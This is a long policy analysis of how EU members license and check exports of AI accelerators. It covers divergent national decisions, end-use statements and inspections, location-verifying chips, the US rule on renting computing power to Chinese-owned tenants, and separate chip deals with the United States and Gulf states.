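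A Milan company selling used A100 chips to a trader in Dubai needs a licence if it has grounds to suspect that they will go to a nuclear missile programme. A Munich company with the same suspicion has no duty under Article 4 to tell BAFA, the German licensing office, unless it knows about the use or BAFA has warned it. A careful company would ask BAFA anyway, but the Munich company also has a reason not to look too closely at its customer, because it would have to notify BAFA if it learned of the use.

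Under a suspicion rule, a small dealer may not know what counts as grounds for suspicion, and might either apply for a license for every sale to be safe or ignore the rule. If many dealers apply for every sale, offices with few staff could spend their time on harmless applications.

Members also vary in how they control other dealings in unlisted goods:

| Optional control | Members using it, May 2026 |
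|---|---|
| Exports of unlisted goods, on the exporter's own suspicion | 16 |
| Brokering of unlisted goods, meaning sales arranged between two countries outside the EU | 15 |
| Unlisted goods in transit through the EU | 17 |
| Technical assistance for unlisted goods | 7 |

The counts include Belgium even where only some of its regions have the control. Croatia, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Sweden have all four controls. Cyprus, Germany, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia have none. Germany is not necessarily lax, because BAFA, its licensing office, can still warn exporters case by case. An office that actively uses a narrow law may stop more sales than one that rarely uses a broad law. The Official Journal of the European Union lists the laws but does not record how often offices use them.

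The catch-all also fits AI chips badly. Heads of government announced the EU's arms embargo on China in a political declaration in 1989, but Article 2(19) covers only embargoes in certain legal forms, such as a Council decision or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. Licensing offices could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the military catch-all covers China. Even if it does, Article 4 defines military use mainly as building goods into weapons or using equipment to develop, make or maintain them, so a server that helps an army analyse satellite pictures may not qualify. Putting the A100 on the common list would avoid these questions, because the exporter would need a licence whatever the suspected use.

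### What the licensing figures show

Members authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). They refused 487 transactions worth about €0.2 billion, roughly one refusal for every 38 individual licences granted.

Comsure's *EU's first report on dual use goods export patterns* gives the Commission's figures for earlier years:

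| Year | Value authorised | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €38.5 billion | 568 |
| 2022 | €57.3 billion | 831 |
| 2024 | €77.6 billion | 487 |

Between 2022 and 2024 the value authorised rose by 35 per cent and refusals fell by 41 per cent. Offices may have become more lenient, or sanctions on Russia may have stopped companies from submitting applications that offices would once have refused. The Commission also changed how it collected the data in January 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

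None of these figures covers accelerators separately, because the EU's entry for them took effect in November 2025. If the Commission keeps to the same schedule, its figures for 2026, the first full year, will appear in mid-2028. They may still be hard to use, because global licences made up 47 per cent of the value in 2024 and the Commission could not precisely break down that value by item or destination.

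To test whether licensing offices decide alike, the Dual-Use Coordination Group could send them all the same few invented chip orders and compare the answers. Refusal rates for each country would not settle the question, because a member that exports mostly nuclear equipment will refuse different deals from one that exports encryption software. The group, in which the Commission and the members discuss how to apply the regulation, met eight times in 2024 and could run the test in a few weeks.

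### Ways to bring decisions closer together

Shared guidance is the easiest remedy, because Article 26(1) already provides for it. The Commission published guidelines in October 2024 for exporters of surveillance technology. It could issue similar guidelines for accelerators, covering how to trace a buyer's owners, how many chips a stated use plausibly needs, and when two chips count as technically the same. Licensing offices could agree to treat the H100, the H200 and Rubin as essentially identical when the buyer is the same. They could also agree to consult each other when a refused buyer reappears under a new company name, even if Article 2(22) does not strictly require it. Guidance would help offices catch many deals altered after a refusal, but two governments could still disagree about Abu Dhabi as a destination.

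Binding criteria would go further. The regulation could require refusal if, for example, a buyer of more than 1,000 H100s would not disclose its ultimate owner. A precise rule like this would probably work, since offices can check whether the buyer has named its owner. A general rule, such as refusing any sale with a serious risk of diversion, would leave offices disagreeing as before. EU members have disagreed about arms exports despite having common criteria, some of which require refusal. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia and France did not.

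A licence from one member is already valid in all the others, but members do not have to recognise each other's refusals. If a German refusal bound Italy, the group in the example would have no reason to apply in Milan afterwards.

Suppose each office would refuse a dangerous deal nine times out of ten, and a group can apply in three members of the union. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that all three refuse is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. So 27 per cent of dangerous deals get through, compared with 10 per cent if the first refusal is final. The real difference is smaller, because a second office sees the first refusal and has to consult.

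Binding refusals also make mistakes harder to correct. If each office wrongly refuses 5 per cent of harmless deals, a group that can apply to three offices almost always gets its licence, while a group bound by the first refusal loses one harmless deal in 20. A member could also refuse a sale to put pressure on another country, and so stop every other member from selling there. A refusal should therefore bind the other members only for a limited time, perhaps 60 working days, and lapse sooner if most of them disagree.

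With a central EU office, applicants could no longer choose where to apply. The office would see every application from a group and every order from a buyer, and BIS would have one European counterpart. It could also employ specialists in AI chips. In 2024, member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff, about 15 each on average, administering controls on more than 1,800 listed items. Few offices that size can employ an AI chip specialist. The Commission's annual report highlights measures from its 2024 White Paper, including a senior-level forum for political coordination, but a central licensing office is not among them.

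The main objection to all of these except guidance is that security is a national responsibility. A government answers to its own voters if its chips end up in a hostile weapons programme. As with the common list, it may also be unwilling to share its intelligence.

This is weaker in law than it sounds, because the Libyan furnace case placed export controls under the common trade policy. Parliament and the Council chose to leave licensing to national offices and could change that. A government could still argue in court that a particular decision concerned its own national security.

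The practical objection is stronger, but it applies less to refusals. National responsibility for security is a good reason to let Germany refuse a sale, but a poorer reason to let Italy approve one that Germany considers dangerous to itself, since a diverted chip can harm Germany wherever it left the EU. Recognizing each other's refusals would also require countries to share less intelligence than a central office would, because Germany could temporarily block a deal without disclosing everything it knew.

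For accelerators, the best combination is common guidance now and temporary recognition of refusals when the regulation is next amended. The amendment should also make offices share new applications of at least a certain size, because a rule about refusals can't help while two offices are unknowingly considering the same order. The Abu Dhabi order would just reach a threshold of 1,000 H100s. The threshold would have to apply to a buyer's total orders over a year, or exporters would split large orders to stay below it. A central office would be worth the political difficulty only if these measures failed, or if the United States offered the EU a single allowance that someone had to administer.

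### The Commission's evaluation

The Commission's current evaluation of the regulation is the most likely occasion for such changes. It began on 25 June 2026, about 11 weeks before the period in which Article 26(4) required one, September 2026 to September 2028. The White Paper had proposed an early evaluation.

The public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October. The Commission said changes might be needed to deal with new security threats and reduce the burden on businesses, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). A separate consultation for specialists closed on 11 September. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* lists among its questions whether the regulation has let exporters in the single market compete on equal terms, which depends partly on how similarly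 national licensing offices decide. Interviews with some affected companies are due to follow, according to PwC's *EU Commission*.

The Commission has until 10 September 2028 to report its main findings. It would then have to propose an amendment, which Parliament and the Council would have to agree on. The previous revision took them from September 2016 to May 2021. At that pace, a proposal made in late 2028 would become law in 2033.

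## Obtaining and checking end-use assurances

A licensing office can rarely observe who will use a chip, so it relies on an end-use assurance, which is a promise by the buyer or its government about who will use the chips, where, and for what. EU members can improve these assurances, and the checks on them, without waiting for a new regulation.

### What each promise binds

| Form | Who makes the promise | Who can act if it is broken | Usual penalty |
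|---|---|---|---|
| End-use statement | The buyer, to a licensing office | The licensing office | The office revokes the licence and refuses later ones |
| Contract clause | The buyer, to the seller | The seller | The seller ends the contract or claims money |
| Approved-operator status | A data centre operator, to BIS | BIS | Loss of the status, and fines |
| Government promise | A government, to the supplier state | The supplier state | Stricter licensing for the whole country |

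The buyer who signs an end-use statement for a European export licence is outside the EU, so a German court, for example, would find it hard to punish a company in Abu Dhabi for a false statement. The buyer's main reason to honour the statement is that it wants to buy more chips later.

The EU's sanctions on Russia offer a model for contract clauses. Since March 2024, Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014 has required exporters of certain goods, including processors, to prohibit their buyers from re-exporting the goods to Russia or for use in Russia. Sales to a few partner countries, such as Japan, are exempt. The contract must include adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of one must tell its national authority. The Commission's template clause lets the seller end the contract and collect a penalty if the buyer breaches it, and requires the buyer to monitor for resale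 by its own customers.

The Munich distributor selling 1,000 H100s to Abu Dhabi needs this clause because the United Arab Emirates is not a partner country. EU law does not require a similar clause for China, but the distributor could add one.

A small penalty may not deter resale. Suppose the chips cost $30 million and the buyer could resell them at a $15 million profit. A penalty of 20 per cent of the price, or $6 million, would leave the buyer $9 million ahead even if the distributor always found out. If the distributor found out one time in four, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million to make resale unprofitable on average. A court might well reduce a penalty of twice the contract price, so the threat of losing future supplies is probably the stronger deterrent.

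A clause also binds only the first buyer. This is a particular problem in the Eurasian Economic Union, where goods can go from Kazakhstan to Russia without a customs check. A European seller should therefore restrict resale inside Kazakhstan as well as re-export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created validated end user status for data centres, a form of operator approval, in October 2024. According to its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, the status covers nearly everything on the control list that a data centre needs, apart from certain military items. BIS reviews the whole company before approving it. The company must have a credible plan for meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a record of doing so, and no ties to the military or intelligence users defined in BIS rules. Applicants also had to disclose their dealings with government and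 military organisations in China and other embargoed countries, according to the BIS notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

These criteria were still in the regulations on 26 August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade rules. The November 2026 rule then removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had revised the programme. An operator should ask BIS what remains before planning a data centre around this status.

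A government can promise things that a buyer cannot, such as admitting foreign inspectors or sharing customs records, though it may need a new law to make companies cooperate. An EU member can promise inspections on its own territory, but it cannot promise to keep chips from moving to another member. In August 2025, the EU made a broader political promise, telling the United States that it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones.

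### What a statement about accelerators should contain

An end-use statement for a machine tool mainly has to establish who will own it and where it will be installed. A statement for an accelerator must also cover tenants, the customers that rent computing power in a data centre, because a customer in Shanghai can use an accelerator in Abu Dhabi remotely. In 1999 the Wassenaar members agreed on a list of commonly used assurances, including ones on location, re-export and on-site checks. The list predates the rental of accelerators, but it is a good starting point for the parts of the statement that don't concern tenants.

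| Subject | What the buyer should state | What an official can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Address, and any other data centres linked to it | Building permit and grid connection |
| Owner | Owner of the chips, operator of the site, their ultimate parents and large shareholders | Company registers |
| Tenants | Each large customer, its ultimate parent and how many chips it can use | Contracts, invoices and access records |
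| Quantity | Model, number of chips, total TPP and, on delivery, serial numbers | The supplier's shipping records |
| Resale | No sale, lease or move without any licence it requires | The operator's equipment register |
| Inspection | Access to machines and records for named authorities | A visit |

The ownership entry should name shareholders as well as the parent because US rules use more than one test. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half owned by such companies. Kharon, a risk-data company, says that indirect stakes count and that several owners' stakes are added together. If three blacklisted companies each held 20 per cent of a data centre operator, the operator would be covered even though none of them was its parent. BIS suspended this rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), so exporters need to check whether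 it has extended the suspension. Naming every shareholder with 5 per cent or more would usually let exporters apply either the parent test or the ownership test.

The US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China provides a model for assurances about tenants. It makes it a condition that the company receiving the chips runs "rigorous" customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Belarus.

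A tenant list made at the time of sale soon goes out of date, because chips stay in a data centre for years and tenants may change every month. The operator should therefore also promise to report any large new tenant before giving it access. A reporting threshold of 3 million TPP, about 190 H100s, would be a quarter of the volume at which the US remote-access rule applies. This lower threshold could let officials notice several related tenants before their combined use became large.

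### Checks before the licence, at delivery and afterwards

Before granting a licence, an office can check company registers, confirm that the site exists and compare the order with the site's electricity supply. At 1.53 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and losses, 20,000 H100s need about 31 megawatts. A site with a 10-megawatt connection could run only about 6,500 of them, so the buyer would have to explain what it planned to do with the other 13,500. BIS can also send an officer to visit the buyer at this stage.

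At delivery, the buyer should record the serial numbers and send them to the seller, who compares them with the shipping list. The licence can set a deadline for this, such as 30 days. The January 2026 rule adds an earlier check for chips going to China: an independent laboratory tests them before they leave the United States to confirm their technical capabilities. PolicyRisk notes that the laboratory must have no financial stake in any party to the sale. The test can catch chips that are more powerful than the licence allows, but it does not show where they go next.

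Afterwards, the operator can report once a year on its chips and tenants, and inspectors can check a sample. A data centre with 20,000 H100s has 2,500 servers of eight chips each. If 125 servers (5 per cent) are missing, inspectors who look for 58 servers picked at random from the delivery list have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is gone. If only 25 are missing, inspectors need to look for about 280 to have the same chance. At five minutes per server, checking 58 takes about five hours and checking 280 takes about three working days.

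Inspectors should choose for themselves which serial numbers to check and give the operator little time to prepare. They also need to read contracts and access records, because looking at the servers doesn't show who is renting them. Repairs provide another check at little cost, since the seller sees the serial number of any faulty server that is returned.

### Inspectors and access to sites

BIS reported about 1,500 end-use checks abroad in fiscal year 2023, for all kinds of goods. It had only around a dozen export control officers stationed abroad and relied on embassy staff and visiting agents for some checks.

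EU members average only about 15 export-control staff each, who mostly process licences. Germany has inspected goods in buyers' countries since 2017, but that programme covers weapons. For chips, European export-control offices depend mainly on documents.

A joint inspection team would be a sensible way to change this. Suppose accelerators had gone to 100 large data centres abroad under EU licences, and two inspectors spent a week on each every year, including travel and the report. The work would take 200 working weeks a year, or about five full-time staff. Few member states could justify such a team alone, but the expense would be small if all 27 shared it.

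Inspectors also need the host government's consent. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, its main blacklist. In December 2022 BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing its checks, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks. The policy seems to work on governments whose companies want American goods. The EU has no equivalent, though a licensing office can refuse further licences to a buyer that turns inspectors away.

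### Chips that confirm their location

A chip can help to show where it is by answering a message over the network. A reference server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, which gives a limit on the distance:

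maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × delay in milliseconds

If a reference server in Frankfurt gets a reply from a chip in 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen or in Warsaw, which is about 900 kilometres from Frankfurt, but it could be in Luxembourg or Strasbourg. The method is therefore useful for confirming that chips are still inside the union, but weak for enforcing a cap on one EU member, because it does not reliably distinguish neighbouring countries.

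A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. An operator may also have good reasons to keep a machine offline. The method fails if someone extracts the key, and even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip.

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported advanced chips, and exporters would have to report chips found in the wrong place. Exporters planning deliveries for 2027 should check whether Congress has passed it, on its own or as part of a larger bill. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can show data centre owners where their chips are.

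Buyers may worry that a location check is a step towards remote control of their machines. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks of this kind, and Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden controls. European buyers would have less reason to worry if an EU body ran the reference servers and the software could return only a signature. Offices could then ask for a location check each year and send inspectors only to sites that failed it or raised other doubts.

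### The US rule on remote access

For years the United States did not treat renting out computing power as an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this position to a January 2009 BIS opinion, which BIS confirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country.

The November 2026 rule narrows this freedom by controlling the supply of chips to data centres that rent out a lot of computing power to certain customers. Sales to buyers with a parent company in China or another embargoed country already needed a licence, and the new rule applies a similar ownership test to these customers.

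A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to such a data centre. Under the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the embargoed countries, and says it will decide licence applications case by case.

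If a data centre starts to provide this much computing power to such customers after the sale, its owner or operator also needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original purchase, such as one that bought its chips second-hand.

Under the threshold of 12 million TPP, an operator can provide up to 757 H100s without a licence, but only 85 Rubin chips. Data centres count together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A company that provided a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Warsaw would exceed the threshold if the sites were linked in this way.

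TPP measures speed, so the threshold appears to limit how much computing power a customer has at one time but not how long the customer keeps it. A customer using 757 H100s for a year at 40 per cent of their dense 16-bit speed could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just short of the 10²⁵ training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. The rule therefore slows the training of large models more than it prevents it, because a customer below the threshold can train for longer.

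Data centres that provided this much computing power to such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026 (until 17 February 2027) to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Public comments close on 19 January, so operators have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. An operator with such a customer should take legal advice on its past and future contracts.

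According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of social networks, requires the customer to use the access exclusively for recommendations, and reporting requirements apply. An operator should put such work on separate machines, because a customer that uses the same chips to recommend videos by day and train a chatbot by night no longer uses them exclusively for recommendations. The operator also needs a way to check what the customer runs, because the same hardware can do both tasks.

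### What EU law controls when no chip leaves

The Dual-Use Regulation does not require a licence to rent out accelerators inside the EU. The chips do not leave the EU, so no goods are exported. Sending listed software or technology abroad electronically counts as an export, but a tenant usually sends its own data and receives its own results.

A trained model could be the most valuable of those results. The EU's 2025 list had no entry for trained models. The United States added one in January 2025, but Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed it. A tenant in Shenzhen can therefore normally download a model it trained in Frankfurt without a licence for the model itself.

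The regulation's controls on technical assistance come closest to covering rental. Article 8 can require an authorisation for assistance related to listed items if those items may be for a use in the Article 4 catch-all, such as weapons of mass destruction. The definition covers repairs, maintenance and "any other technical service", including services provided electronically. An office could argue that renting out H100s is such a service, but the other examples involve helping someone make or operate an item, so a court might disagree. The definition also requires the assistance to go to a third country, or to a foreign resident who is temporarily in the EU, so it would not cover rental to a tenant's German subsidiary.

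EU sanctions go further for Russia. Since late 2025 they have banned the supply of high-performance computing services, including computing on accelerators, to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. The EU can therefore control computing as a service when its members agree. An operator can check a company register to see whether a customer is established in Russia. The US test, which looks at the customer's ultimate parent, takes more work but also covers the subsidiary in Berlin.

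The EU could adopt a narrower measure for other countries. Operators would report any tenant above the US threshold whose ultimate parent was in a country under an EU or US arms embargo, and the national office could stop the service on specific security grounds. This would give European officials the information that only BIS now gets. A general ban would be harder to justify, since much of what Chinese companies do with rented chips is ordinary business. It could also provoke retaliation. EconoTimes reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the US rule.

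### A tenant in Frankfurt

Suppose the cloud company in Frankfurt owns 20,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 317 million. It bought them lawfully in 2025. In January 2027 a company in Berlin asks to rent 2,000 of them for six months to train a language model. The Berlin company's ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen.

The cloud company should work through the case in this order:

1. It asks for the tenant's ownership and checks the answer in company registers. The Shenzhen parent brings the tenant within the US rule, even though the tenant itself is German.
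2. It works out the volume. The 2,000 chips have a TPP of 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the threshold.
3. It looks for other tenants with such parents. The rule's wording leaves some doubt about whether unrelated customers count together, so the safe course is to add them up.
4. It asks about the work. Training a language model does not qualify for the recommender exemption.
5. It applies to BIS and gives the tenant no more than 757 chips until it has a licence, or fewer if it has other tenants of this kind.

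The company does not need an authorisation from BAFA, and the Dual-Use Regulation does not require it to tell BAFA about the tenant. If the tenant's parent were in Moscow, the ban on services to companies established in Russia would not, as written, apply to the Berlin subsidiary, but the company would have to make sure it was not really serving the parent.

The contract could also affect the company's next order. As worded, the US rule applies to chips that will be used in a data centre serving such a tenant, not only to those the tenant will use. If the company later buys 5,000 more accelerators for the same site, its supplier may need a licence for all of them. A tenant with a tenth of the existing chips could therefore delay the whole data centre's expansion. The company could avoid this by putting the tenant in another data centre that is not linked to the first.

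If the company had served the tenant since June 2026 instead, it would have until 17 February 2027 to get its licence. It would be wise to apply early and prepare to reduce the service to 757 chips, because BIS must grant the licence, not just receive the application, before the 90 days end.

Moving the tenant to Warsaw would make no difference under the US rule, which covers data centres everywhere. Companies that do not expect to buy American chips again are the most likely to gain from ignoring the rule, while a European cloud company that needs new accelerators every year risks losing much more.

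### One form for 27 members

When an exporter gives BAFA a buyer's end-use statement, the buyer is normally making its promise to Germany. If the Italian office later considers an order from the same buyer, it may ask for a new statement in a different form. This takes up the buyer's time and makes contradictions harder to find. A buyer could tell Germany that it had no Chinese tenants and tell Italy that it had two without either office noticing.

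Once one member has checked a statement, the others should accept it on matters of fact, such as who owns the buyer and whether the site exists, but remain free to judge the risk themselves. They also need to know how the first office checked those facts. Italy could rely on a report that BAFA visited the site in March and counted 1,000 chips, but it would learn little from a note saying only that BAFA accepted the statement. If offices had to accept each other's statements without this information, buyers would submit theirs wherever the checks were weakest.

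A common form would need the entries in the table above and a few legal terms:

- The buyer makes its promise to the licensing offices of all members, so that any of them can act on a breach.
- It agrees that they may share the statement with one another and, where there is also a US licence, with BIS.
- The statement expires after 12 months, and the buyer reports new owners or large tenants before then.
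- It has a reference number that stays with the chips' serial numbers, so that a later owner has to replace the statement.

The Commission and the members could agree on such a form as guidance. Requiring every office to use it would probably take an amendment to the regulation. Companies will object to sending their customer lists to 27 governments. A central database could partly address this by showing each office only the buyers in the applications it is handling.

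One member government cannot make promises on behalf of another. If Germany lets BIS inspect its data centres, that does not give BIS the right to inspect any in Poland. To qualify for a single tier, the members would need to sign the same text or have the EU negotiate for them, and each would have to be able to carry out its terms.

The common form would still leave out most chips in the EU. A buyer in Warsaw that orders accelerators from a seller in Frankfurt needs no European authorisation, so no European office normally receives an end-use statement, though BIS or the supplier may have one. Members could fill this gap with the EU database to which data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must already report their energy use. That is enough power for about 390 H100s, so any site able to provide more than 757 of them should already be reporting. The EU would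 have to change the law to add chip numbers, owners and large tenants to those reports, and to let licensing offices see them.

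## Handling separate deals with outside governments

An outside government that wants something from a customs union often approaches one member first, because one government can answer faster than the whole union. The deal can give that member better access to chips than its neighbours, or commit it to controls they don't have. A deal with a country outside the union can also open a new route for chips. The Gulf states, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan are examples.

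### The Dutch arrangement of 2023

In October 2022 the United States stopped American companies from equipping China's most advanced chip factories without a licence. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still sell there, so the United States asked both governments to join in. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023 but published no text. Other EU members had to infer its terms from what the Dutch government did next:

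- On 8 March the trade minister told the Dutch parliament that new controls on lithography machines were coming.
- On 31 March Japan announced controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, which took effect on 23 July.
- On 1 September the Dutch licence requirement took effect. It covered ASML's newer immersion machines, which print chip patterns through a thin layer of water.

The seven months between the deal and the Dutch controls gave buyers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling older orders, so the deal may explain only part of the rise.

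The arrangement did not stop the United States from acting alone either. In October 2023 it used its own law to restrict two older ASML models that the Dutch rules left out. The Netherlands regained authority over those models in September 2024 by adopting the American limit in its own licensing rules, so ASML then applied to the Dutch government for licenses instead of the American one.

Chinese buyers could not buy immersion machines from another member, but the Dutch list also covered some deposition equipment, which lays thin films on a wafer. Until the common list was extended to this equipment in November 2025, a company in Austria or Germany could normally have exported it without a licence. The deal could also reduce orders for two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, which are both German, but Germany had no formal say in it.

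### The EU's promises of August 2025

The EU negotiated as a bloc when it settled a tariff dispute with the United States in 2025. In the joint statement of 21 August, the EU said it intended to buy "at least $40 billion" worth of American AI chips for its computing centres (quoted in Bertuzzi, 2026, *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*). It also planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States said it would try to make chip exports easier once those requirements were in place.

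At $30,000 each, $40 billion buys about 1.3 million H100s, with a combined TPP of about 21 billion. The Commission cannot order companies to buy them, and the statement sets no deadline for the purchases. Part of the sum would come from public projects, since the Commission has planned up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, and those chips would cost roughly $15 billion at the same price. Private cloud companies would have to buy the rest, and many would probably have done so anyway.

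The security term is harder to measure because the statement does not specify which American requirements the EU should match, or by when. The EU has since put accelerators on its common list and extended its controls on chipmaking equipment. It has not copied the American licence requirement for renting out computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

The Commission reads the statement more generously than its wording supports. It told the Council in 2026 that the statement guaranteed the EU's access to advanced chips, and that it would seek American confirmation of access "without any export restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. But the statement contains only a promise to try to ease exports, and it refers to the EU as a whole without saying that every member must get the same access. If the United States brought back tiers, Poland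 could argue that they broke the spirit of the deal, but it would have no clause to rely on.

### Joining Pax Silica one by one

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the supply of AI chips and of the minerals, machines and energy behind them. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is not legally binding. Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which leaves each government with its own export controls. They will also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. When a union member signs, the United States still gains a separate channel to that member's government.

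The Commission wanted the EU to join the Pax Silica alliance as a bloc. It first needed the Council's approval, because the European Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission could not sign even a non-binding agreement with an outside country without that approval. The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 27 March 2026. Paulic's *Semiconductors* reports that France feared the alliance would mainly serve American economic interests. French diplomats denied that France had been alone and said that seven other members had the same objections, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026).

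Paulic's *Pax Silica* lists Italy, Finland, Denmark, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands as wanting a quick signature in April. Finland had already joined on its own, and Greece and Sweden had done the same by the beginning of June. Bertuzzi writes that these separate decisions increased the pressure on Brussels to join collectively. The decisions also weakened Brussels's position in the talks, because the United States could gain European members without answering France's questions.

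The ambassadors approved the mandate on 3 June, 68 days after the first attempt. Its terms, as Agence Europe describes them, were meant to keep the members together:

- The Commission informs the Council regularly and asks for its guidance before meetings and on any change to the initiative.
- It works with the Council to maintain EU unity.
- Export controls stay under the Dual-Use Regulation, and the division of powers between the EU and its members does not change.

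A Commission official signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June, on behalf of the EU according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The mandate did not stop members from signing as well. The Netherlands and Germany announced at a summit in Washington the same week that they were joining, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that draws on the Financial Times. The United States can now raise a chip question with the Commission, with The Hague or with both.

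The second text was more contentious. In November the United States proposed turning the alliance into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to its language on superintelligence, the risk to their regulatory autonomy and its vague definitions. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the San Francisco Declaration counts software, materials, components, knowledge and production processes as sensitive technology if their improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. The EU's common list, by contrast, describes items precisely enough for exporters to check their products against it. A government that signed the broader wording could come under pressure to restrict goods that no European list mentions.

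Nine countries, none of them EU members, signed a declaration on AI supply chain security with the United States on 15 November. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), reported that the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign that week. The declaration contains no common control list and no binding restrictions. Its five working groups could still produce more specific commitments, so a member that signs should ask for the Commission to attend their meetings.

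The alliance is only one way a member could get separate terms. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the German think tank GPPi, describes an American plan for a list of ready-made AI export packages that include everything from chips to applications. If each package came with its own security conditions, two members that chose different packages could end up with different duties for the same chips. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the EU and the United States were planning a technology dialogue that would include chip supply chains. That dialogue would be a better place to settle such conditions, because any agreement would apply to all 27 members.

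### The Gulf agreements

The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council have had a customs union since 2003, but they did not negotiate with the United States over chips as a group. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each made their own agreements in 2025. The large companies central to these agreements were G42, an Emirati company that had removed its Huawei equipment to get American chips, and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

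| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity discussed in May 2025 | Reportedly up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips for Humain over five years |
| Approved for the local company in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent |
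| Security terms | National rules closer to American ones, protection against diversion, and reporting to the US Commerce Department | Security and reporting conditions set by the Commerce Department; Humain also said it would not buy Huawei equipment |
| Investment terms | Emirati money for US data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates | A wider Saudi pledge to invest in the United States |

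The GB300 is a 2025 Nvidia chip that performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. Each approval therefore covered about 2.1 billion TPP, or 2.7 times the three-year cap that the whole country would have had under the abandoned tiers.

Deliveries have been slower than the headline figures suggest. G42 and Humain received no chips under these approvals in the first six months after the May announcements because the Commerce Department had not yet granted the approvals. The clearest public figure comes from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the Emirates and had licences for another 60,400. If Microsoft calculated these equivalents by total processing performance (TPP), the two amounts together come to about 409 million TPP, a fifth of what G42 alone may buy. US law keeps licence information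 confidential, so outsiders have to rely on company announcements for delivery figures.

Neither approval helped buyers in Kuwait or Oman. All six Gulf states now face an American licence requirement based on destination, but two of them have companies with large approvals and governments with direct access to the White House. A Kuwaiti bank that wants computing power could apply for its own chips and wait, or it could rent from G42 in Abu Dhabi, which would keep the investment in the Emirates.

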